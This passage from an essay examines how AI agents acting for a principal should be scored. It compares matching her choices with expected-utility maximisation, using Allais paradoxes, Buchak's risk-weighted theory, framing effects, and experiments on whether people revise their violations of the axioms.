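This time the switch starts at the gamble, and the principal can pay 10 to lock it there. She knows that if she leaves it unlocked and the game continues, she will change it to the sure 3,000 for free. Leaving it unlocked therefore gives her a 25% chance of 3,000. She prefers a 20% chance of 4,000, even after the fee, so she pays for the lock. Yet she could have had the 20% chance of 4,000 for free by leaving the switch alone in both rounds.

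Gustafsson builds a related money pump for the Allais choices. A fair coin gives the principal option B if it lands heads and option C if it lands tails. She prefers A to B and D to C, so she will pay to swap whichever way the coin lands. But an even chance of A or D is the same lottery as an even chance of B or C. Both give a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, so the swaps cost her money without improving her odds. If she looks ahead, she will pay a smaller fee before the toss to rule out the swaps, which means paying to keep a lottery she already has.

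These arguments don't cover the whole theory. The lock rules out strict reversals like the principal's, but Gustafsson needs stronger assumptions to get the full independence axiom. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump. A person who violates continuity may pay a penny to remove an arbitrarily small risk, which could be foolish but isn't a guaranteed loss.

The economist Peter Hammond argues for expected utility without relying on fees or an exploiter. *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond, 1988) represents a decision problem as a tree that branches at every choice and every chance event. Hammond requires people to choose in the later part of a tree as they would if that part were the whole tree. He also requires that the results they choose depend only on which results are available, not on the tree's layout.

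Under the requirement about later parts, a principal who takes the sure 3,000 in the sure-thing question also takes it on reaching the second round. The two-round game offers the same results as the scaled-down question, so under the requirement about layout she must choose the 25% chance of 3,000 in the scaled-down question too. This consistency between the two questions is what independence requires. If her choices also satisfy a continuity condition, she must be maximising expected utility. Hammond later derives completeness, transitivity, independence and a similar rule for uncertain events from the requirement to avoid predictably regrettable consequences. He also shows the converse, that choices satisfying these four conditions always meet that requirement.

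### Does the past count?

Gustafsson and Hammond both assume that a person's choice should depend only on what can still happen. The principal could reject that assumption and keep her preferences.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argues that someone who cares about a lottery as a whole has no reason to forget the risks she has already run. When the principal reaches the second round, she has already borne a 75% risk of getting nothing. If V ranks whole lotteries for her, she should still be comparing

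V(25% chance of 3,000) with V(20% chance of 4,000),

and not V(3,000 for sure) with V(80% chance of 4,000). She preferred the 20% chance of 4,000 beforehand, so she still prefers it now. She never wants to move the switch back, and a lock is worth nothing to her.

Machina's reply works, but it makes the principal's history matter in an awkward way. On this view, two patients with the same prognosis and the same two treatments to choose from could rationally choose differently because one has just survived an illness that kills most people and the other has been healthy until now. An agent choosing for them would need a record of past risks, and it isn't clear how far back the record should go. Many people also don't seem to carry risks forward like this. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimated that people commit the common-ratio violation less often when experimenters present the choice in stages,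 which suggests that they ignore the first stage.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended another way out, which he called resolute choice. The principal plans before the first round to take the gamble, and later sticks to the plan because she made it. Like Machina's principal, she pays no fees, but she has to turn down the sure 3,000, which she would otherwise prefer by then. Gustafsson rejects resolute choice. He considers paying for the lock sensible given what the principal wants, but he faults the preferences that stop her from relying on her own later choice.

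A person needs willpower to stick to such a plan, and it is fair to ask whether this kind of willpower is rational, but software can stick to the plan without it.

### Binding the agent in advance

Suppose the principal tells her agent before the first round to take the gamble if the game continues. An agent that follows this instruction never pays to move the switch. The principal also has no reason to buy a lock, because the instruction already commits the agent to the gamble. This holds only if she can't change the instruction between rounds. If she can, she will tell the agent to take the sure 3,000, and a lock becomes worth paying for again.

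The agent could instead carry out the opposite plan and take the sure 3,000 on arrival. That avoids the fees too, so the exploitation argument gives no reason to prefer either plan, and neither does independence. The principal might favour the plan she made in advance because she made it with the whole lottery in view. Or she might favour her wish on arrival, because by then the 75% risk is behind her and she is choosing between prizes she can still get.

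An agent that copies her wishes at each moment does worse than either plan. When the switch starts at the sure 3,000 and she doesn't look ahead, this agent pays for both moves. Its match rate is 100%, yet it leaves her 10 or 20 poorer than an agent that did nothing. This is a good reason not to compute a match rate one decision at a time. The natural remedy is to score whole plans, and an agent can pass that test while violating independence. Such an agent takes the sure 3,000 when someone offers it outright, and follows the plan she made in advance in the two-round game.

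Some writers use exploitation arguments to predict that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, since developers and competition will eliminate any system that others can exploit. Arbital argues more cautiously that if people never see a powerful AI system going in circles, they can treat it by default as roughly an expected-utility maximiser. If so, an evaluator could assume that any good agent satisfies the axioms and check only whether it has the right utility function.

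Critics have found several gaps in this prediction. An exploitable pattern of choices loses the agent money only if somebody discovers it and can offer the right trades in the right order. An agent that satisfies every axiom can still lose money to a trader who knows more, so developers may gain more from teaching an agent about markets than from removing its last inconsistency. Perfect consistency over finely described situations also takes an impractical amount of computation.

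The prediction also rules out little unless something limits the utility function. An agent that moves the switch twice and pays 20 is maximising expected utility if its utility function assigns enough utility to moving switches. An evaluator who lets the utility function vary freely can never mark an agent down, so she has to fix the function before looking at the agent's choices.

### Should a competent delegate repeat the principal's errors?

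People often delegate because they expect the agent to choose better than they would. On this argument, their violations of the axioms are errors that a competent agent wouldn't repeat, so an evaluator shouldn't reward the agent for copying them.

The premise about competent delegates is hard to dispute, since nobody wants an accountant who reproduces their arithmetic mistakes. But the premise that the violations are errors assumes what the argument needs to prove. Some errors are easy to recognise because the principal would withdraw the choice on learning a fact. Suppose she refuses an operation because she thinks it works 60% of the time, when it works 90% of the time. An agent that knows the true figure should use it. In the 3,000/4,000 pair, she already knows every probability and amount, so no missing fact explains her choices.

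Expected utility is most useful when nobody disputes the principal's attitude to risk. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice cares only about her average payoff. She can open a box that contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. The average is −$12.50, so without help she leaves it shut. Her agent, Bob, can first rule out at random one of the three amounts that aren't in the box.

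An agent with Alice's attitude to risk would open the box only after ruling out the −400, earning her about $29 on average. Bob's utility is the square root of a gain, or minus the square root of a loss, so he opens the box after ruling out either the −400 or the 25. If he leaves it shut when indifferent, Alice's average gain falls to about $23. Expected-utility scoring can separate the value of Bob's information ($29) from what Alice loses because his attitude to risk differs from hers ($6). Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should delegate even if Bob charges a fixed fee of $50, but by this calculation the fee is more than his information could earn her on average.

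Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that assuming expected-utility maximisation idealises both the agent and the principal, since neural networks may have intransitive preferences or choose differently in different contexts. But they defend the assumption as giving a lower bound on the difficulty of alignment. They argue that if handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment even when both parties are transparent and rational, handing decisions to opaque systems can only be harder.

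That is a plausible reason for caution about handing everything to an AI agent. It doesn't support scoring the Allais principal's agent by expected utility, because the theorem compares the agent's ranking of options with the principal's expected utilities, and she has none. The paper leaves two extensions for future work, to agents that don't fit its model and to sequences of decisions. The two-round game needs both, because its principal violates independence and it includes a choice that comes after a chance event.

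### Steering the agent through framing

People's choices depend partly on how a product is described, and sellers write the descriptions. If an agent copies those choices, a seller who knows the pattern can get the choice he wants by changing the wording. An agent that maximises expected utility over final amounts ignores the wording, which looks like a strong reason to prefer it.

The sure-thing question alone shows the problem. A seller can offer the principal 3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000. He can also credit her account with 4,000 and ask whether she would rather give back 1,000 or accept a 20% risk of losing all 4,000. Both versions offer the same final amounts with the same probabilities.

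Prospect theory with the 1992 parameters predicts that she answers the two versions differently. When the seller describes the options as gains, she takes the sure 3,000, as before. When the seller describes them as losses, she gambles. If losing 1,000 has a value of −1, losing 4,000 has a value of about −3.39. A 20% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 0.257, so the gamble has a value of about −0.87, which is better than the sure loss. If an agent faithfully reproduces both answers, the seller can determine which option it picks by choosing how to describe them.

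The danger is real, but an agent can avoid it without obeying independence. It can rewrite every offer as a plain list of final amounts and probabilities, then choose what the principal chooses from such lists. She gets the sure 3,000 in one question and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the other, however the seller describes them. Those two choices still violate independence, but she is protected because the agent treats identical lotteries identically, which is a much weaker requirement than maximising expected utility. The evaluator has to choose the standard description, though, and with a principal this sensitive to wording, that choice will sometimes determine the answer.

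A standard description doesn't protect her from products that sellers design around her attitudes. With the same parameters, an agent that copied her would value a 1% chance of 10,000 at about 370, so it would choose that ticket over a sure 300, even though the ticket pays only 100 on average. An expected-utility agent with a risk-averse or risk-neutral utility function would refuse that trade, but sellers could still exploit it by lying about the probabilities or hiding the better options.

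Whether the seller has taken advantage of the principal depends on why the principal values the ticket so highly. If she knows the odds and likes long shots, the agent has bought her something she wants. If she gives the 1% chance more weight than she would endorse on reflection, the agent has helped the seller overcharge her. An evaluator who marks the agent down for buying the ticket is assuming that her valuation is a mistake.

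## Why score the agent by the principal's own choices?

Under the own-choice standard, an agent that buys the principal a long-shot lottery ticket gets a full score if she would have bought it herself. People can want things that are bad for them, so this standard needs a defence as much as expected utility does. Its defenders say that the decision belongs to the principal, that her attitude to risk may be reasonable, and that she won't trust an agent that takes risks she would refuse.

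### Whose decision is it?

The argument from authority goes like this:

1. The principal lives with the result, and without an agent the choice would be hers.
2. Nobody should replace a competent adult's choice about her own affairs, without her consent, because they think another choice would be better for her.
3. An agent that takes the 80% chance of 4,000 for a principal who would take the sure 3,000 does exactly that.
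4. So the agent should choose as she would.

The second premise is a ban on paternalism. Clatterbuck and colleagues follow the philosopher Gerald Dworkin in defining paternalism as interfering with someone's autonomy, without her consent, in the belief that it will benefit her. They add that there might always be some reason against paternalism, though an extreme case could outweigh that reason.

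The argument supports the own-choice standard best when the principal has asked the agent to choose as she would. If she has instead asked it to get the highest average return on her pension and not to bother her about it, an agent that copied her nervous choices would be disobeying her. Her authority covers her instructions as well as the choices she would make, and the two can differ.

Although a low score doesn't itself override anyone, developers train and select agents on such scores. If an agent loses points for copying a principal's refusals to gamble, developers will end up with agents that gamble on her behalf.

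The case for respecting how the principal takes risks is less clear than the case for respecting what she wants. Thoma, in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), describes a patient who values every year of life equally. With one treatment she will certainly lose 2 years, and with the other she has a 10% chance of losing 18. She would lose only 1.8 years on average with the second, but she would choose the first. A doctor who picks the second for her agrees with her about what matters and overrides only her attitude to risk.

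Whether this wrongs her depends on why she is cautious. If she dislikes the gamble in itself, the doctor has given her something she didn't want, even if she loses no years of life. If she is cautious only as a way to keep those years, and the gamble pays off, it is hard to name anything she has lost. Thoma thinks the case for deferring to her is strong in the first case and doubtful in the second. Similarly, if a shopper always takes the left-hand one of two identical lettuces, handing him the other one doesn't disrespect him.

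The lettuce comparison is too weak for choices like the patient's, because the shopper's habit makes no difference to his dinner, while the doctor exposes the patient to a serious loss she would have avoided. Thoma argues more convincingly that a cautious person might still want her representative to be more daring. If so, her own choices are a poor guide to what she wants from an agent, and an evaluator would do better to ask her.

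### A reasonable attitude to risk

The second defence is that a principal who breaks the axioms may have nothing to correct. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known theory on which this is true. Her *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017) adds a risk function r to utilities and probabilities, to represent how much weight a person gives to what happens in better and worse cases.

List a lottery's outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The risk-weighted expected utility is

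REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The principal is sure of getting at least the worst outcome, so its utility counts in full. Each further term is the gain in utility over the next-worse outcome, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that much. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with an 80% chance gets a weight of 0.64, and one with a 30% chance gets 0.09.

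Buchak's example is a choice between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a start-up with a 20% chance of utility 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. The start-up has the higher expected utility, at 4.01. But someone with the risk function r(p) = p² values it at 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 ≈ 3.10, so she keeps the job. She can value money and free time exactly as much as somebody who joins the start-up and still choose differently.

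For the Allais choices, let nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, again with r(p) = p²:

| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| B: 10% chance of $5 million, 89% of $1 million, 1% of nothing | 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| C: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| D: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.20 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 |

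An expected-utility maximiser with these utilities chooses B and D. Buchak's chooser takes A and D, the popular pattern. Moving from A to B lowers her chance of getting at least $1 million from 100% to 99%, which reduces the gamble's value to her by 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199. Moving from C to D lowers that chance from 11% to 10%, which reduces the value by 0.0021. Each move also gives her a 10% chance of $5 million rather than $1 million, which adds 0.01. This gain is smaller than the loss in the first case and larger than the loss in the second.

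The same risk function can't produce the violation in the 3,000/4,000 pair. With u(0) = 0, she takes the sure 3,000 if u(3,000) is more than 0.8² = 0.64 times u(4,000). She takes the 20% chance of 4,000 if u(3,000) is less than 0.2²/0.25² = 0.64 times u(4,000). These conditions can't both hold, and the same is true for any risk function that is a simple power of p.

Other cautious risk functions do fit these choices. With r(p) = (p + p²)/2 and utility equal to money, the 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.72 × 4,000 = 2,880, so she prefers the sure 3,000. In the scaled-down question, the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 480 and the 25% chance of 3,000 is worth about 469, so she prefers the chance of 4,000. But with this function she makes the popular Allais choices only if the utility of $5 million is between about 1.11 and 1.27 times that of $1 million. An agent that borrowed one of Buchak's textbook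 examples would misjudge some principals, as would one that used standard prospect-theory parameters.

The risk function resembles prospect theory's probability weighting, but Buchak intends it as part of a theory of rational choice. Her cautious chooser judges a 99% chance correctly but cares more about how things turn out in the worse cases. Buchak argues that utilities and probabilities alone don't determine how to combine them into a single value for a gamble, and she sees no reason why averaging should be the only rational way.

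*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) distinguishes coherent attitudes to risk from reasonable ones. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be perfectly coherent but still give the worst case far too much weight.

If Buchak is right, an evaluator shouldn't mark an agent down merely because its choices violate independence. But that doesn't by itself justify scoring the agent by how often its choices match the principal's. A principal with a reasonable risk function can still misread a question or choose carelessly, and an agent that copied the mistake would gain a match while lowering the principal's risk-weighted expected utility. Buchak's theory fits better with a score that measures how far the agent's choices fall short of the best available option, judged by the principal's own utilities and risk function, if someone can estimate both.

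### Does Buchak's theory survive its critics?

Ahmed, in the review *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, remarks that people's departures from expected utility in practice may be irrelevant to how they should choose. Buchak relies instead on the reasons people can give for their choices. Option A guarantees a million, which no other option does. Options C and D will both probably pay nothing, so a person choosing between them might as well try for the larger prize. Buchak's formula can represent this reasoning, which expected utility cannot.

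Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, doubt that Buchak's formula represents it once the outcomes are fully described. Someone who wins a million dollars can still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit. Expected utility allows an analyst to group all those possibilities under "$1 million" and use their average utility. Buchak's theory doesn't, because grouping outcomes changes how risky the gamble is.

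Thoma and Weisberg therefore replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on the prize's utility with a standard deviation of 0.2. With r(p) = p², A is then worth about 0.887 and B about 0.900, and D still beats C. Because A is no longer a sure thing, Buchak's cautious chooser picks B and D, as an expected-utility maximizer would. Thoma and Weisberg tried risk functions from p up to p¹⁰, and none restored the popular pattern of A and D. They also think p² is already extreme, since a person with that function and utility linear in money would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

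In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) first disputes the numbers. For most people, $5 million probably has much less than twice the utility of $1 million, and a million mostly protects a person from the worst outcomes, so the curves should be lopsided. With a utility ratio of 1.3 and strongly lopsided curves, she reproduces the popular choices for spreads up to about 0.17. She also replies that people accept the thought experiment as stated and treat the million as a guaranteed improvement. Their reasoning is sound for that idealised choice, which is enough to show that expected utility leaves something out.

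The second reply works as a defence of the theory but makes it harder to use for scoring agents. A principal may answer a simple question about guaranteed outcomes, then ask the agent to manage her pension, where no outcome is guaranteed. If her aim is to protect herself in the worst cases, an agent that copies her answers could go against her own risk function.

The philosopher James Joyce revives the charge of exploitation. His example is Jacob, who has r(p) = p² and utility linear in money. One bookmaker sells, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 with probability 0.3. A second bookmaker will buy the same ticket for 50 cents. Taken alone, the ticket is worth 0.3² = 9 cents to Jacob, so he won't buy it. He also won't sell such a ticket for less than 51 cents, since he would have only a 70% chance of avoiding a $1 payout, and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. He turns down both offers and misses the certain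 profit of 40 cents he would make by accepting both.

Buchak answers that Jacob should consider the offers together. If he knows that both are coming, he buys and then sells, because that plan is best by his own standards. If he doesn't know about the second offer, he misses the profit because he lacks information, which can happen to anyone. This seems right, but it is a problem for a simple match rate. Suppose an evaluator asks Jacob about each offer separately, he rejects both, and the evaluator then gives both to his agent. The agent accepts both and earns him 40 cents, but it matches neither of his answers.

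### Will people trust an agent that takes risks they would refuse?

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue, but have not tested, that a mismatch in risk attitudes can be expected to damage trust. The running example suggests how this could happen. If an agent always chooses an 80% chance of 4,000 over a sure 3,000, the principal will get nothing about one time in five, and each time she will know that she could have had 3,000. Over ten such choices, she has about an 89% chance of getting nothing at least once. The ten gambles pay 32,000 on average, but have about a one-in-three chance of paying less than the 30,000 she would get from the sure option.

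She might trust the agent anyway if she understood the trade-off. Clatterbuck and her co-authors give the example of retirement savings. Someone who picks the safe option for every investment will very probably end up with far less than someone who includes riskier ones. They reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab of hypothetical portfolios from 1970 to 2014. A conservative portfolio turns $10,000 into about $390,000, with a maximum loss of 14%, while an aggressive one turns it into about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. A saver who sees those figures can accept risks she would refuse one at a time.

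A principal's trust in an agent is also poor evidence that the agent deserves it. The principal who pays to move a switch and then pays to move it back might trust an agent that does the same for her. User acceptance matters to developers, but an evaluator still needs to know whether the agent's choices were good.

### Is the agent a proxy or a tool?

Clatterbuck and her co-authors think the right attitude to risk for an AI agent depends on what kind of agent it is. On their view, a proxy agent represents the user and should replicate her attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is a means to good outcomes, and developers set its attitude to risk or limit it tightly. Among human agents, they count lawyers and personal assistants as representatives, but not doctors or travel agents.

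The proxy model fits an assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in the user's name. If the assistant is much bolder or more timid than she is, it misrepresents her to other people, and she may not feel that she shares responsibility for its actions. A match rate is a natural score for such an agent. She controls the agent by calibrating it to herself, and she can predict what it will do because she knows herself.

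With a tool, the principal keeps control by choosing among products with different, clearly described levels of risk, and she predicts results from their track records. She doesn't need to approve each choice. An evaluator would then check whether the product leads to good outcomes and takes the level of risk stated on its label.

Letting her choose from a menu of tools can respect her authority even if none of them copies her, but it may not give her what she wants. If every tool maximises expected utility, she will have to give up one of her choices in the 3,000/4,000 pair.

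Developers can also mix the models. In what Clatterbuck and her co-authors call deference with guardrails, developers calibrate the agent to its user but block unreasonable attitudes. A self-driving car shouldn't cut across lanes at 30 miles an hour over the limit just because its owner drives that way. The guardrails apply Buchak's distinction between coherent and reasonable attitudes, though somebody still has to decide which attitudes are unreasonable.

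### Beyond preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject both matching preferences and maximising expected utility as the aim. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change over time and conflict across contexts. A principal who is cautious with her savings at work and reckless with them at a casino has no single preference for an agent to match. An agent that simply satisfied her preferences would also ignore why she has them.

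One argument against expected utility is that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. It isn't necessary because an agent can avoid exploitation even if no single utility function fits its preferences. The theory also doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable, so following it isn't sufficient.

They would instead judge an AI system by norms that suit its role. These would be task-specific criteria for a narrow system and the ideal of a good assistant for a general one, and everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate them. This explains why copying the principal's choices seems right for an email assistant and wrong for a self-driving car. But an evaluator can't score a system this way until somebody writes down what its role requires. A good assistant's duties would surely include some deference to the person she assists, so the disagreement between the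 two standards could recur as a disagreement about the role.

### What do human agents owe their clients?

Regulators have already written down the duties of financial advisers. The European Union's MiFID II directive requires firms that give investment advice or manage portfolios to find out about a client's knowledge, finances and objectives. Their recommendations must suit the client and, in particular, fit her risk tolerance and ability to bear losses. In the United States, the suitability rule of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, also includes risk tolerance in a customer's investment profile.

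Suitability works much like deferring to the client's choices within limits. Risk tolerance is an attitude, so the adviser has to learn it from the client. Her ability to bear losses depends mostly on her finances, and it can rule out a risk she would gladly take. For example, a retiree who is eager to put her only savings into one volatile stock has the risk tolerance but not the ability to bear the losses.

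These rules don't require the adviser to predict every choice. An adviser who judged the principal in the 3,000/4,000 pair to be "cautious" and took the safer option both times could meet a reasonable standard of suitability while matching only one of her two choices.

Human agents also have some freedom to hold back. Clatterbuck and her co-authors point out that a financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all her savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help. A doctor needn't order every possible test for an anxious patient. According to Thoma, the philosopher Luc Bovens thinks it reasonable to choose more cautiously for others than they would for themselves, partly because the person choosing feels responsible for bad results. That reason doesn't easily apply to software, though it might apply to the developers who are responsible for it.

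People don't consistently defer to others when choosing for them. Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which found that what people choose for others is relatively unrelated to what they predict those others would choose. They are sometimes more cautious on another's behalf and sometimes less. Ordinary behaviour therefore offers little support for the own-choice standard, but people may be failing to do what they ought to.

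### What if the agent doesn't know her attitude?

According to Buchak, if the agent knows the person's attitude to risk, it should use that attitude. Otherwise, it should choose as the most cautious reasonable person would.

In Buchak's example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the injury is equally likely to be a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat will relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice will leave him in moderate pain if it is a spasm and mild pain if it is a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks a person could reasonably choose either treatment for themselves but should choose ice for the acquaintance. She thinks applying heat would be open to criticism even if it worked and even if he would have chosen it.

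Buchak contrasts this with buying him ice cream. If most people like chocolate, that is a good reason to buy chocolate. But if most people would take the risk with heat and a sizeable minority wouldn't, the majority's view doesn't justify taking it for him. Her rule therefore conflicts with scoring by match rate. If 70% of people would choose heat, an agent that knows nothing else about its principals matches more of them by applying heat, but she would fault it each time it did so.

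Her justification is that bad results need a stronger defence than good ones. Someone left in intense pain can ask why the agent didn't use ice, and "heat might have worked" is a weak answer unless the person in pain was willing to take that risk. Good results still need some defence when another choice would have done better, so the rule doesn't require the agent to consider only the worst case. More recently, Buchak (2026) sets out a general schema that treats taking risks for one person much like distributing benefits among many.

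Thoma thinks the special status of caution needs more explanation, and reports a kind of counterexample from another philosopher, Hecht. Risk-seeking on another person's behalf may be permissible if the gamble could lift that person to a minimally decent life. If the principal needs 4,000 for an operation and 3,000 would buy her nothing useful, the cautious-looking option guarantees that she goes without the operation. One could answer that 3,000 and nothing have nearly the same utility for her, so even a very cautious chooser would gamble. That answer saves Buchak's rule in this case, but only if the agent knows what the money is for.

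### Choices that change with the wording

The most serious objection to the own-choice standard is that there may be no fact about what the principal would choose. If prospect theory is right, a seller can change the principal's choice by describing the same amounts as losses instead of gains. An agent that treats the two offers as the same can't match both choices. Its match rate then depends on which wording the evaluator used, and so does any claim that it respected the principal's wishes.

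Defenders can reply that this discredits only the choices that change. An evaluator could put each decision to the principal in several wordings and score the agent only where her answer stays the same. If she takes the sure 3,000 and prefers the 20% chance of 4,000 however the options are worded, a seller's phrasing doesn't explain her choices, and there is more reason to think they reflect what she wants.

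The reply is sound, but it may justify fewer of the disputed choices than its defenders would like. Far fewer people made the popular Allais choices when Conlisk presented them in three steps. If his groups were alike, at most a quarter of those who made the choices in the standard format would also have made them in the three-step format. The choices that survive such a test will also tend to be easy ones, where one option is clearly better and the two standards probably agree.

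People can make stable choices for bad reasons. Joyce suggests that people make the Allais choices because the sure million changes what they think they already have, so that ending up with nothing feels like a loss. Buchak agrees that such changes are irrational, but thinks they explain only some people's choices. She cites a 2003 study by Adam Oliver, in which 14 of 38 people showed the Allais pattern in choices about health. Of the seven who explained both choices, two gave reasons like Buchak's, two gave reasons more like Joyce's, and three mixed the two.

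Seven people are far too few to estimate how common each reason is. But all seven made the same pair of choices, so an agent that saw only those choices would have treated them alike.

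## Are the violations mistakes that the principal would want corrected?

Someone who makes the Allais choices may be able to defend them, or she may have made a mistake she would want to correct. One way to find out is to show her that her choices conflict with an axiom and let her choose again. The best-known early case is Leonard Savage, a statistician who built his own version of expected-utility theory. When Allais put his questions to Savage in Paris in 1952, Savage's answers violated his own theory. After thinking it over, he reversed a preference and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

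The case for either standard depends on how many people would react as Savage did. If most principals reject a violation once they see it, an agent that copies it serves them badly but still gets a perfect score under the own-choice standard. If most understand the conflict and keep their choices anyway, it is much harder to argue that a competent agent should correct them.

Under the reflective standard, an evaluator scores the agent against what the principal chooses after seeing that her choices conflict with an axiom. The score can be an ordinary match rate, with her revised choices in place of her original ones. In the 3,000/4,000 pair, the scores depend on what she does about the conflict:

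| After seeing the conflict, the principal | Expected-value maximiser | Risk-averse maximiser | Agent that copies her first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| switches to the 80% chance of 4,000 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| switches to the 25% chance of 3,000 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| keeps both answers | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A reflective score relies on the principal's own judgment of which of her choices was wrong, since the axioms alone don't determine this. But people can also revise their answers for bad reasons, so the score's reliability depends on the procedure that produced the revisions.

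### Arguing with people about the axiom

Savage argued that people facing the Allais choices should ignore the 89% chance that both options share. Allais replied that it matters because, in the first question, it makes winning the million certain under option A.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical choices of this kind, showed them arguments for choosing differently, and let them choose again. Few changed their answers, and violating the axiom remained the most common pattern.

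Researchers in Germany later repeated the exercise with 147 people and real payments. The 60 people who at first violated the axiom, in one direction or the other, read Savage's argument, and 32 of them switched to answers that satisfy it. The other 87 read Allais's argument, and 33 switched to answers that violate the axiom, so the total number of violators went from 60 to 61.

The researchers argued with everyone, not just the violators, and found that a short argument can move people either way. Had they argued only with the violators, they could have reported that more than half corrected a mistake. The arguments did change which violations people committed. The Allais pattern and its reverse were about equally common beforehand, but afterwards 50 people showed the Allais pattern and only 11 the reverse. Nobody had argued for the reverse pattern, and many who had started with it gave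 it up.

### Letting people choose their own rules

People may revise their choices because an expert has just told them they were wrong. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this by first asking people which rules they wanted to follow. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unspecified lotteries paying between $0 and $30. Participants could make a later choice themselves or let the rule make it for them, which in effect meant delegating to a very simple agent.

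Eighty-three percent of participants wanted to delegate their choices to the independence rule, and 90% to dominance, the rule of taking the lottery with the better chance of beating every amount. To check whether people would accept just any rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each one. Only about one in ten participants selected these.

Participants then made 33 lottery choices for themselves, many taken from earlier experiments that had found violations. Of those who had selected the independence rule, 75% violated it at least once. Across all the rules, people broke the ones they had selected 30% of the time and the ones they hadn't selected 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

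Finally, the participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had selected. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither, and any of these decisions could determine their pay.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: choose the same way when the same pair comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
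| Irrelevant alternatives: the best of three options also beats each of the others in a pair | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: changing a part that both lotteries share doesn't change the choice | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the few remaining cases, people changed their choices but still broke the rule, or changed their choices and dropped the rule as well.

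Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes by the participants' own standards, though they warn against generalising too far. Overall, participants changed their choices 47% of the time, but the rate differed greatly between rules. People who broke the independence rule changed their choices about a third of the time and were more likely to do nothing.

Doing nothing is hard to interpret, because these participants kept their choices but also kept saying that they wanted the rule to choose for them. Some were probably tired. The share of conflicts that participants left alone rose from 31% the first time a given rule came up to 40% the last time, which is only weak evidence of fatigue. In a separate treatment, where people faced more conflicts on average and paid $1 if they wanted to choose without the rule, the share rose from 33% to 65%.

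Others may not have understood the conflict. The three rules that people were least likely to follow after seeing a conflict all involve mixing lotteries, and Nielsen and Rehbeck can't tell whether participants disagreed with the rules or found them confusing. People can also like a rule in general and still want an exception in a particular case.

### Would people revise towards any rule?

The opposite rules give a rough idea of how many revisions come from a wish to be consistent, whatever the rule. The opposite of independence requires a person who prefers one lottery to another to reverse her preference when both are mixed with a third. It is hard to imagine anyone living by that rule, but participants who had selected it and then broken it changed their choices to fit it in 24% of 29 cases, compared with 34% for independence itself.

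Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment on independence with 500 people. Participants' choices conflicted with independence in 471 cases and with its opposite in 216. Whichever rule they had broken, people changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time. They dropped independence in 24% of conflicts and its opposite in 22%. If Savage's reasoning had persuaded them, they should have revised towards independence much more often than towards a rule that contradicts it.

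The comparison is imperfect because people who select an absurd rule may differ from everyone else. Online participants who scored lower on understanding questions were more likely to select the opposite of independence. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, people who had selected both a rule and its opposite changed their choices in 40% of conflicts with the sensible rules and 19% of conflicts with the opposite ones. That is a real difference, but the figures pool all six rules.

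The online data give another reason for caution. Participants with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence (36%) as to drop it (17%). Those with above-average scores did the two about equally often, at 27% and 30%. People who changed their choices to fit independence made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 for those who dropped it. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that quick agreement can be a sign of strong preference, but it can also come from avoiding effort.

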